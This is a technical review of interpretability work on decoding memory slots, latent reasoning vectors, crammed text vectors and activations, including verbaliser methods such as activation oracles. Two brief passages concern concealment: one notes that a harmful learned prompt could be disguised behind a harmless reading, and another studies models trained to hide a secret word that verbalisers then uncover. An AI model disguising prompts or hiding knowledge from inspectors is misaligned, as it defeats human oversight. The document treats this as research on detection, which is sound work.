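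For the arithmetic models that needed their vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the correct reasoning in the vectors' ten top-ranked words. One problem asks how long somebody spent on 3 crosswords of 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus of 5 minutes each. The steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and 30, 40 and 70 appeared among those words in the right order. A search program worked backwards from the answer and counted a solution only if it found every step.

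| Reasoning the program looked for | Share of problems where it was found |
|---|---|
| Any correct solution, when the model answered correctly | 65% to 93% |
| Any correct solution, when the model answered incorrectly | 24% to 36% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems | 2% to 8% |

The last row shows that the program doesn't find a solution in just any list of words. But the figures in the first row are high partly because the program could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. When it could use only numbers from the vectors, the figure fell from 93% to 65% for the best model and from 65%–71% to 8%–17% for the other three. Those three models mostly stored results rather than the numbers used to calculate them.

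Dilgren and Wiegreffe also altered numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed accordingly. In 67% of the problems that the best model answered correctly, they found a complete chain of steps that passed all three such checks. This is good evidence about what determines a vector's content, but it doesn't show what effect the vector has afterwards, and they don't claim that the model uses the decoded steps.

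### Patching the vectors

A patching experiment on a CODI model with about a billion parameters did test this. The researchers used 1,000 three-step arithmetic problems generated from 20 templates. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Vocabulary projection showed the 8 in the third latent vector and the 16 in the fifth. The researchers then made a series of changes:

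1. They replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, averages from problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, and averages from problems with a different result clearly lowered it. At the other positions, neither made a difference.
2. They replaced the fifth vector with one for a specific different result. If it stood for 20 instead of 16, for example, the answer should change from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted new answer much more often than after a random replacement, though still not very often. The question itself still pointed to the old answer.
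3. They blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's internal vectors over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% for the undisturbed model. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, and vectors with different results didn't help.

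This strongly supports Premise 3, because the decoded number predicted both which replacements would do harm and what the new answer would be. The result applies to a small model and simple problems with a fixed structure.

Other models gave the opposite result. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) randomly swapped the latent vectors of Coconut models between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For comparison, they did the same with written reasoning.

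| Model | Accuracy with latent vectors, before and after swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% |

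The vectors had some influence, since some answers changed, but they contained little that helped with the particular question. This may be because the models never learned to store anything useful in the vectors. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on one of the two sets of logic puzzles for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent vectors unnecessary.

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports similar results for models that write latent vectors while answering questions about images. Replacing the vectors with random noise, or setting them all to a value close to zero, barely changed the answers on three benchmarks. Any picture decoded from such a vector would show very little about how the model reached its answer.

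Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, interpret their own interventions more favorably, concluding that latent vectors are faithful, compressed reasoning steps with a causal role. Yet removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the vectors from one problem into another changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for written reasoning. Chang and colleagues emphasize that 48.3% of the latent transplants pushed the model toward the other problem's answer, but the expected rate is 50% if pushes in both directions are equally likely by chance.

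The strongest effects came from small edits designed to make the correct answer more likely, which changed up to 24.1% of answers. This shows that the model responds to changes in the vectors, but not that it ordinarily stores anything useful there, because an edit chosen for its effect on the answer can work even if it doesn't. The reported results include no random edits of the same size, which would show how much of the effect depends on the edit's direction.

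### Vectors that work but can't be read

A vector can also affect the output even when decoding it produces nonsense. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which researchers calculate from a model's internal vectors and add back to make the model perform a task. To make one for antonyms, Nadaf averaged the internal vectors for prompts with 15 correct examples and subtracted the average for prompts with 15 incorrect ones. Adding the difference at an early layer can make the model give antonyms without any examples.

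Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which gives 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The answer counted as readable if, at some layer, vocabulary projection of the model's unsteered internal vectors ranked it among the top ten words more than 10% of the time.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
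| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

The largest gap on the Llama base model was for naming capital cities, where steering reached 88% accuracy but the answer was readable in at most 5.6% of cases. Projecting the function vectors themselves gave mostly meaningless word fragments, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf suggests the vectors encode an instruction, such as "give the capital", which later layers carry out.

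The table compares steered outputs with unsteered internal vectors, so it can't show whether the answer becomes readable once steering has started. When Nadaf checked this separately, readability for object colors in one Mistral model rose from 0.012 to 0.918 after steering, but readability for capitals in the Llama model stayed below 0.08. Part of the Llama gap may come from the scoring. At the last layer, vocabulary projection is the same calculation that chooses the next word, so a correct first word should be readable there. But for most tasks, steered answers seem to have counted as correct if they appeared anywhere in a five-token output, while the projection was checked for a single token.

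Regardless of that comparison, the meaningless projections show that failing to decode a vector is weak evidence that it does nothing. Function vectors are not memory slots, and a researcher adds them from outside, but a slot could hold an instruction in the same way. A researcher who inspects only the slots that decode to something recognisable could then miss others that matter more.

### How to test a slot

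Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, criticized earlier work for doing no more than guessing a network's strategy from pictures. They trained networks with a writable memory of 20 cells to output a sequence in reverse. Plots of where one network wrote and read, averaged over 500 sequences, suggested that it stored the first item in cell 17, put each later item in the next cell, and then read the cells backwards.

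The strategy predicts which item each cell should hold at each moment. Wang and colleagues collected the contents of one cell from all 500 sequences, labeled each with the predicted item and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. Contents with the same label formed clear clusters. Labels from a wrong hypothesis were mixed together on the map. They also applied the method to a network that evaluated arithmetic expressions using a stack, a memory where the last item stored is the first one removed.

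The wrong labels were a useful control, but the check tests only what the cells contain. The network's controller has its own internal memory, so in principle it could produce an item without reading the cell. A direct test would overwrite cell 18, which should hold the second item, with the contents of cell 18 from another sequence. If the network reads the item from that cell, the second-to-last output should change to the other sequence's second item, and the other outputs should stay the same.

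The same approach works for a decoded slot. Suppose that a slot in MemAE decodes to a nine with a long, straight tail.

1. **State the prediction.** If the network uses the tail, deleting the slot should make it worse at reproducing long-tailed nines, mainly in the pixels of the tail.
2. **Hold the addressing weights fixed.** In MemAE, changing a row changes both what the network reads and when it reads it. Reusing the weights from an ordinary run isolates the effect of the content. In a memory with separate keys and values, it is enough to change only the value.
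3. **Delete the slot.** Compare the damage on nines with long tails, nines with short tails and inputs that don't read the slot.
4. **Swap the content.** Put in a slot that decodes to a nine with a curved tail. The tails in the output should become more curved.
5. **Edit one feature.** Change the slot just enough to shorten the decoded tail. Outputs from full reads should get shorter tails too, without changing in slant or width.
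6. **Make control edits.** Apply random changes of the same size to the slot, and make the same deletions and swaps in other slots with similar weights. Also swap in a slot that decodes to nearly the same picture, which should have little effect.

Deletion is less straightforward than it sounds. In the earlier example with slots (4, 0), (0, 5) and (−2, 10) and weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are several ways to delete the first slot:

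| Change to the first slot | Read vector |
|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 2.0) |
| Fill it with zeros | (−0.2, 2.0) |
| Remove it and rescale the other weights | (−0.7, 6.7) |
| Replace it with the average of all three slots | (0.3, 5.5) |

Some of these vectors may be unlike anything the decoder has received before, so a bad output could result from unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the slot's content. Swapping similar slots reduces this risk. It also tests a more specific prediction, because many kinds of damage can make a nine worse, but few would give it a particular new tail.

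A model may use a slot's content even if deleting that slot has no effect. In three of the four versions of *RecMem*'s memory, the 16 slots were nearly identical, so deleting one would change almost nothing even if the model relied heavily on their shared content. Researchers should therefore also delete groups of slots that decode to similar pictures, and compare the effect with that of deleting random groups of the same size.

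## Recovering text from a language model's memory vectors

When a language model compresses a known passage into a few vectors, researchers can compare the regenerated text with the original word by word, which they cannot do with a nine decoded from a memory slot because there is no original. They can also store text that the decoder could not guess, such as random words, to separate the vectors' contribution from the decoder's.

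### A passage in 128 slots

Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, built a system that compresses passages of up to 512 tokens into 128 vectors, which they call memory slots. It works as follows:

1. The encoder is a copy of the language model Llama with a small trainable addition, about 1% of the model's size. It reads the passage followed by 128 special memory tokens.
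2. The encoder's output vectors at those 128 positions are the slots. The encoder writes them anew for each passage.
3. The decoder is the original Llama, unchanged. It receives the slots in the place where the passage would normally stand, then a marker that asks for the text back, and generates the passage token by token.

The decoder can draw on all 128 slots for every token, without a separate addressing step. Training adjusts the encoder so that the decoder can regenerate the passage and predict the text that follows.

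Recovery was almost perfect for passages of up to about 300 tokens. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU score was still above 98. (BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and 100 means they are identical.) But a typical output at that length matched the original exactly for only about the first 60% of the passage. Versions with 64 or 32 slots did much worse on long passages.

The text mostly still reads fluently where it contains errors. In one example, "The results prove" came back as "The experimental evidence proves". Ge and colleagues compare such changes to the slips people make when they memorise a text. The same output contains a worse error. In the original, a learning method called ICL behaves similarly to another called finetuning, but the regenerated text reads "ICL behaves like us to the same extent". A reader without the original might not notice that the content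 had changed.

### Predictable and random text

To test how much the system depends on ordinary language, Ge and colleagues also compressed two kinds of unnatural text. One was patterned random text, which they made by replacing every token with the next one in the model's vocabulary list, and the other was completely random. All passages had 512 tokens. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gives to the correct token, so $e^{-\text{loss}}$ gives a typical probability.

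| Text | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 99% | 99.3 |
| Patterned random | 1.63 | 20% | 3.5 |
| Completely random | 4.55 | 1% | 0.2 |

Patterned text contains no more information than the original, since anyone who knows the rule can shift every token back. Its unfamiliar appearance was enough to ruin the reconstruction. The slots also had more than enough room for random text. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a random token takes about 15 bits and 512 of them take about 7,700 bits. Each slot holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, and together the slots can hold more than 8 million bits.

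The BLEU scores understate how much information the slots hold. If the random tokens were all equally likely, a decoder with no information would give the correct token a probability of 1 in 32,000. This decoder gave it about 1 in 95. The slots therefore retained a good deal of information about the random text, but not enough for the decoder to choose the right token, and a few wrong choices lead to errors in the rest of the output.

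Ge and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the model's memory resembles human memory. A simpler explanation is that the encoder learned to compress only ordinary text. We can't tell from the table whether the encoder failed to write the random text into the slots or the decoder failed to read it out.

### One vector for a whole passage

Removing the encoder helps to separate these explanations. The researcher puts a single vector $e$ in front of a passage $x_1, \dots, x_n$, keeps the language model frozen, and adjusts only $e$, in thousands of small steps if necessary, to lower

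$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid e, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The result is a vector that makes this particular model produce this particular passage. Every new passage needs its own search.

Sastre and Rosá (*Memory Tokens*, 2025) tried this with 20 passages from each of three sets of English and Spanish text. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 8B regenerated all 60 exactly, including those from a set that averaged 237 tokens. Smaller models did worse. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model regenerated 3 of the 20 passages from that set, and GPT-2 regenerated none.

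Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for the limit. They tried 50 passages at each of a series of lengths and recorded the greatest length at which the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. They also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the passage the vector removed. For Llama 3.1 8B they found the following:

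| Text | Longest passage (tokens) | Uncertainty removed by the vector (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Published books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction from after October 2024 | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The fan fiction is newer than the model, so the model can't have memorised it in training. The random words rule out a decoder that merely continues in a plausible way. They also suggest that the trouble with random text in the In-Context Autoencoder lay largely in its encoder, since a frozen Llama can produce hundreds of random words from one suitable vector. (The comparison is imperfect, because the models differ and a random sequence of real words is easier than a random sequence of tokens.)

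Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy for the 1,568-token result by teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, even after a mistake. In free generation, the model has to continue from its own output. When Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, let the model generate freely from such vectors, average accuracy fell from 99.96% to about 40%, though it varied enormously between passages. The few errors that remain under teacher forcing tend to fall on the first or second token, and in free generation everything after them goes wrong.

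Tarasov and colleagues solved this by lengthening the passage one token at a time for as long as the model could reproduce all of it from the vector. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B regenerated an average of 1,438 tokens without error.

### The capacity sum

A vector that holds 1,500 tokens sounds impossible if one thinks of a vector as standing for one word. The arithmetic is less surprising. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so it takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits to specify one of them. For the whole passage, that makes

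$$1{,}568 \times 17 \approx 26{,}700 \text{ bits}.$$

The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each:

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}.$$

The vector therefore has more than twice the capacity needed to store the passage. It doesn't have to supply all 26,700 bits, because the model can predict much of an ordinary text from the preceding words. For the books, the vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty, less than a fifth of the total, and the decoder's prior accounted for the rest. The decoder's share is harder to measure in image models such as MemAE.

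This also explains why random passages had to be shorter. The vector supplied a similar number of bits for all three kinds of text, but each random word uses more of them. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that a passage of any length fits if its total unpredictability is below a limit specific to the model.

The "×1500" compression in the paper's abstract is a reduction in the number of vectors the model has to process. The vector takes up more storage space than the passage saved as plain text, whereas an ordinary compression program such as zlib shrinks the same books to less than half their size.

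### How the text lies in the vector

Exact recovery is strong evidence for Premise 2, that the content was in the slot. It shows that the vector and the decoder together are enough to produce the passage. The frozen model was not trained on the fan fiction, and it produces a different text when given a different vector, so whatever it could not predict must have come from the vector.

How much text a vector can reproduce depends on the network that decodes it. Tarasov and colleagues cut language models down to their first few layers, retrained them briefly, and searched again for vectors that reproduce text. For Qwen3-8B, the number of tokens that one vector could reproduce rose from 119 with one layer to 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, although the vector's size stayed the same.

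Recovering the text also doesn't show how it is organised within the vector. Nobody has identified the part of a crammed vector that holds the third sentence, for example, and there may be no such part. Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same 64-token passages from different random starting points. Two vectors for the same passage were often no more alike than vectors for different passages, and reconstruction always failed somewhere on the straight line between the two. *CoRoVA* (2025), which describes a system for completing computer code, also reports that small changes to such a vector often led to completely different text.

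A different way of storing text gives more orderly results. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) shows that a frozen model can produce hundreds of tokens in one step, instead of one at a time, from two suitably arranged learned vectors. With only one vector, it produces no more than a single token. Vectors for the same text form connected regions, with smooth curved paths joining the vectors. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko and Palkin (2026) found that one of the two vectors tends to capture more of the meaning. The two vectors therefore have different roles, but neither can be decoded alone.

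Systems with an encoder don't divide the text neatly among their vectors either. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) found that compression vectors often take information from the same parts of the text and little from others. If the slots of the In-Context Autoencoder behave similarly, slot 40 does not correspond to any particular sentence.

### Storing a text and using it

Sastre and Rosá could get the model to reproduce the text stored in these vectors, but not to use it in other ways, such as answering questions about it. They expect that further training would help.

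Tarasov and colleagues found that crammed vectors hurt the model's performance. They took multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and put a crammed vector for that text in front of it. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, although the model could still read the original text. On another test, where the model had to write out its answer, it produced almost no valid answers with the crammed vector, while a random vector made little difference.

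The team then blocked the model's access to the vector in some of its layers. Blocking access in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but ruined the reconstruction, so the same early processing produces the recitation and disrupts the other task. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting and does not encode meaning in a form the model can use flexibly. This is plausible, but the test measures interference with another task, which could occur even if the vector contained usable content. A strong push to recite would be enough to lower the scores.

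Training can make stored text usable. Ge and colleagues trained their encoder further on passages with questions and answers. They then had GPT-4 compare a Llama 2 chat model's answers from 128 slots with its answers from the full passage. The answers from slots were better in 19.6% of cases, equally good in 35.0% and worse in 45.4%. With 256 slots, about 22% were better and about 22% were worse. But good answers don't reveal which facts the slots contain. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of compression methods, notes that it is hard to tell what a compressed state preserves, or where information was lost when an answer is wrong.

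### What ordinary vectors retain

All of these vectors come from training or a search aimed at storing text. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested how much of the input can be recovered from the vectors that language models ordinarily compute. Badger froze the model and trained a new decoder to recover a whole passage from the last layer's vector for its last token. The table gives the share of tokens recovered from 512-token passages for two network designs.

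| How the encoder was trained | Masked mixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| To regenerate its input (autoencoder) | 77.0% | 33.5% |
| To predict the next token | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Not at all | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A network trained to predict the next token did barely better than one with random parameters. Larger models trained on far more data did little better. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, recovery was 34.8% for passages of 16 tokens, 11.2% for 64 and 5.3% for 512. Badger's explanation is that predicting one token usually requires only a few earlier ones, so training does not push the model to store the whole passage in one vector.

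These figures are lower bounds, because each decoder had limited training and a better one might recover more. To check the method, Badger discarded an autoencoder's decoder and trained a new one for its frozen encoder. The new decoder recovered most of what the original had (77.0% against 91.8% for the masked mixer), so the method doesn't miss much in vectors trained to be easy to decode. It could miss more in other vectors. A language model in ordinary use also has access to its vectors for all the tokens, so it may still have the text even when little can be recovered from the last vector.

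The autoencoders also depended on predictable language. Their loss was far higher on random tokens, and autoencoders trained only on random tokens did not improve.

Badger also found that a decoder can fail to use vectors that hold nearly all the information in a passage. When a decoder was trained to copy a passage with both these vectors and the preceding tokens available, the vectors did not help, presumably because predicting from the preceding tokens was easier to learn. The decoder used the vectors only after it had first been trained with the vectors alone.

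*ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) measured the gap between what vectors hold and what another model can get out of them. Its method divides a text into chunks of varying length, each just short enough for a decoder to recover from one vector. Chunks average 6.5 to 12.2 tokens, depending on the setting. Li then trained Llama 3 8B to read the vectors without turning them back into text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from reading the vectors, another text's vectors, text regenerated from the vectors, and the original text.

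| Task | Own vectors | Another text's vectors | Regenerated text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 74.3 | 24.5 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Exact last word of a passage | 10.0 | 5.5 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| Questions about ten documents | 17.0 | 18.0 | 33.0 | 36.0 |

The reader identified topics as well from vectors as from text. It did only slightly better on exact words than when given the wrong vectors, although text regenerated from ReconSpan's codes was nearly as useful as the original. Training on that task raised the last-word score to 20.1%, still far below 72.5%. The comparison is imperfect because Li regenerated the text from vectors for isolated chunks, whereas the reader's vectors also reflect all the preceding text. Even so, successful reconstruction is a poor guide to what another network can do with the same kind of vector.

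### Reading a vector as words

Regenerating a passage from a vector requires a decoder that produces text. Many vectors inside language models have no such decoder, so researchers often use vocabulary projection instead, which ranks tokens with the model's own output layer. That layer has a row of numbers $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the tokens are ranked for a vector $h$ by the product $h \cdot u_w$, from highest to lowest.

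This always gives a list of words, even if the vector represents none of them. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading a readable result can be. They studied learned prompts, which are vectors placed before a frozen model's input to make it perform a task. To read such a prompt, researchers replace each vector with the word whose input vector has the highest dot product with it. Their model, GPT-2, uses the same word vectors for input and output, so this method is close to vocabulary projection.

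The team trained prompts for five classification tasks with an extra term in the training objective:

$$\text{task loss} + \gamma \times \text{distance to a chosen text}.$$

The chosen text was one of 62 that were irrelevant to the task, either an instruction for another task or a random sentence. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the prompts read almost word for word as the chosen text, and their accuracy was on average within about 2% of that of prompts trained without the extra term. One prompt that sorted news items by topic with 89.2% accuracy read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another, for judging the sentiment of film reviews, read as a line of computer code. Prompts that read as a correct description of their task worked no better than those that read as irrelevant text.

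This is possible because many different vectors map to the same word. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "cat" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1). Then (3, 1) reads as "cat" because its dot products with the two word vectors are 3 and 1. So does every other vector whose first number is larger than its second, such as (3, −5). The reading discards the differences between these vectors, but the model's layers can learn to respond to those differences in any useful way.

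The prompts built by Khashabi and colleagues show that a reading can be fluent, specific and unrelated to what the vector does. The team made them deliberately, so they aren't evidence that readings are usually this wrong. The team also points out that somebody could hide a harmful prompt behind a harmless reading. The trick worked poorly with very short texts of about four words, and it reduced accuracy less in larger models.

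### When the reading method is at fault

Vocabulary projection also fails by returning fragments for a vector that has a clear meaning. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, give two reasons. The method can return only single tokens, which are often parts of words, and it compares vectors from every layer with the output layer's rows, although vectors in earlier layers may be organised differently. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point about internal vectors and input word vectors, and adds that later work therefore trains a decoder on pairs of vectors and descriptions.

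LatentLens needs no training. It compares a vector with vectors that the same model computes for words in real sentences:

1. Run about 3 million image captions through the language model and store the vectors for their words at eight different layers.
2. Take the vector to be explained and find the stored vectors most similar to it, by cosine similarity.
3. Return the words they belong to, along with their sentences.

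Krojer and colleagues tested this on 15 models that process images together with text. These models turn each patch of an image into a vector and pass it to a language model as if it were a word. A vector counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of its top five words fitted the patch or the rest of the image. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with people's. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of the vectors were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% by comparison with input word vectors, and 24% by vocabulary projection.

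Vocabulary projection did worst in early layers, where it produced interpretable words for fewer than 25% of the vectors in the nine models built for the study. In some of these models, the share reached 60% to 80% near the final layer. Even there, the words it produces may not describe the input. For an image patch showing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but vocabulary projection returned "potato" because the output layer predicts what comes next, as in "couch potato".

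The vectors entering the language model often resembled text vectors from its middle layers more than those from its first layer. This explains why the older methods missed so much, since neither compares a vector with anything from the middle of the model.

Some of LatentLens's lead may come from its captions, which describe things that appear in photographs. Even a randomly chosen caption word is therefore more likely to fit a photograph than a random vocabulary entry, which may be a punctuation mark. Swapping the descriptions between images would show how many matches arise by chance. Krojer and colleagues didn't study whether the meanings they found affect what the model does, so the result is relevant to Premise 2 but not to Premise 3.

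Memory slots differ from image patches, but they too may have a clear meaning even when vocabulary projection yields only word fragments. The fragments may be a fault of the method. Crammed vectors would be a good test of a reading method because we know which passage each one produces. If the method finds none of that passage's words or topics in the vector, its failure on an unfamiliar slot is weak evidence that the slot is empty.

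## Having a second model describe a vector in words

A verbaliser is a language model that takes a vector from inside another model, called the target, and describes it in sentences or answers questions about it. It can express a plan or an instruction, which a ranking of single words can't. But its prior information about the world is unusually rich for a decoder, so it can write something plausible about a vector that contains very little. This makes Premise 2, that the content came from the vector, harder to establish here than with pictures.

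Researchers have tested verbalisers mostly on activations, the internal vectors a language model computes for each token in ordinary use, and hardly at all on memory slots.

### Asking questions about a vector

*Patchscopes* (2024) describes the basic procedure. A researcher might, for example, want to know what information a model has computed about a country by the time it has processed the country's name.

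1. Run the target on a text that mentions the country, and copy the internal vector for the last token of the name from one layer.
2. Give the verbaliser, usually a second copy of the same model, a new prompt such as "The capital of X is".
3. When the verbaliser reaches X, replace its own internal vector there with the copied one and let it continue.

If the verbaliser completes the sentence with the right capital, the copied vector was at least enough for it to identify the country. A prompt like "Tell me facts about X" is open-ended. When both models are the same, the method needs no training.

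In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the target's internal vectors. The training data come from artificial conversations in which the assistant is instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. Pan and colleagues recorded the target's vectors for parts of each conversation and trained the verbaliser to use them to answer questions whose answers follow from the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The verbaliser receives the vectors for every token in the passage, whereas Patchscopes typically inserts one. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LatentQA answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%.

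Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider mix of about a million examples. They kept Pan's questions and added two kinds of task. One asks yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The other asks for the tokens that came just before or after the ones whose vectors the oracle receives, and it needs no human labels. To insert a vector $v$, they put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and change the oracle's own vector $h$ at that position:

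$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 2, the formula stretches $v$ to length 10 before adding it, so the oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its length.

### Training on reconstruction

These training methods require vectors whose content somebody already knows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement with an autoencoder that encodes vectors as English text. One model, the verbaliser, turns a vector $h$ into a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector $\hat h$. Training lowers the average of $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. The reconstructor learns directly from the original vectors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training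 favors the ones that let the reconstructor come closest to the original.

This objective does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude-written summaries of the text that led up to each vector. Later they penalize the verbaliser for drifting from how it wrote after this first stage.

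The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always returning the average vector. The first stage alone gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions have helped researchers explain puzzling behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, and before anything in the message plausibly hinted at it. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer. These examples support the explanation independently of the descriptions.

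### Answers without any vector

Suppose the target is given the text "United States" and the verbaliser outputs "the currency is the dollar". The target may have computed "dollar" and represented it in the vector. But the vector may represent only the words "United States", with the verbaliser adding the dollar from its own knowledge. In that case, the description reveals nothing about the target beyond its input, which the researcher already has.

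Li and colleagues tested how much of the verbalisers' success this could explain. They first gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no internal vectors. The table shows the average over six kinds of question.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Neither method beat the model without vectors on average, although LatentQA with Llama did significantly better on the two kinds of question about athletes. Patchscopes did worst, even though the team inserted each vector into every layer of the verbaliser in turn and accepted the answer if it appeared in any of the outputs.

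Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the target's internal vectors and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used the vectors for all tokens, this method also averaged 64%. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by recovering the input text and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same problem as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

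The third experiment used people who don't exist. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies that gave each person a country of origin, a favorite food and four other attributes. They then asked verbalisers without this training about the people, using the target's vectors. In one set of biographies, the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the names. In another, the team shuffled the attributes, and in a third they invented both names and attributes. Averaged over the six attributes, the scores were as follows:

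| Biographies | Text and question only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LatentQA named the right country of origin for 72% of the people in the first set and 3% in the second. Its success evidently depended on what the names suggest. Li and colleagues think Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled set mainly by luck, because it had many attempts and there are a limited number of sports and board games.

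Finally, they reversed the setup and trained only the verbaliser on the invented facts. LatentQA averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. Any correct answer must have come from the verbaliser, because the target had not been trained on those facts. When both models were trained on them, LatentQA averaged 24%, so training the target as well did not improve the result.

These experiments show that a correct description can come entirely from the input text and what the verbaliser learned in training, but not that it always does. The zeros for the invented people may also have occurred simply because the vectors didn't contain the answers. A small classifier trained directly on the target's vectors reached only 25% on a related set with at most ten possible answers per question.

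*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to turn the vector back into text and another to answer questions from that text without access to the vector. Users can then check which text an answer was based on, although the second model may still add information from its training.

### Facts that were not in the text

The best evidence against this criticism comes from a test in which neither the text nor the verbaliser could have supplied the answer. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of the model Gemma, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They trained the oracle only on vectors from the original Gemma, which had not been trained on any secret word, and the prompts didn't contain the word either. The oracle still named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals.

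They also repeated the test with shuffled biographies, using their own version of the data. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbaliser to about 14% for the full oracle on open models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore recovered some information that only the target had learned, but they were wrong most of the time. They were not trained to express doubt, so a reader could not tell from an answer whether it was a recovered fact or a guess.

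*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between the internal vectors of a model and its secret-keeping version, found by subtracting one vector from the other. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. Subtraction is a useful control if both models process the same text, because it removes much of what the text contributes to the vectors.

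A verbaliser may also recover information in the text that the target can't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 question wordings, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own internal vectors than when it read the text. Unlike in Li and colleagues' results, the reader with the text did worse. Some of the gain may still come from the verbaliser. It was first trained on a stronger model's summaries of the features most useful for predicting the next token, which may have taught it to detect clues that Qwen3-8B usually misses.

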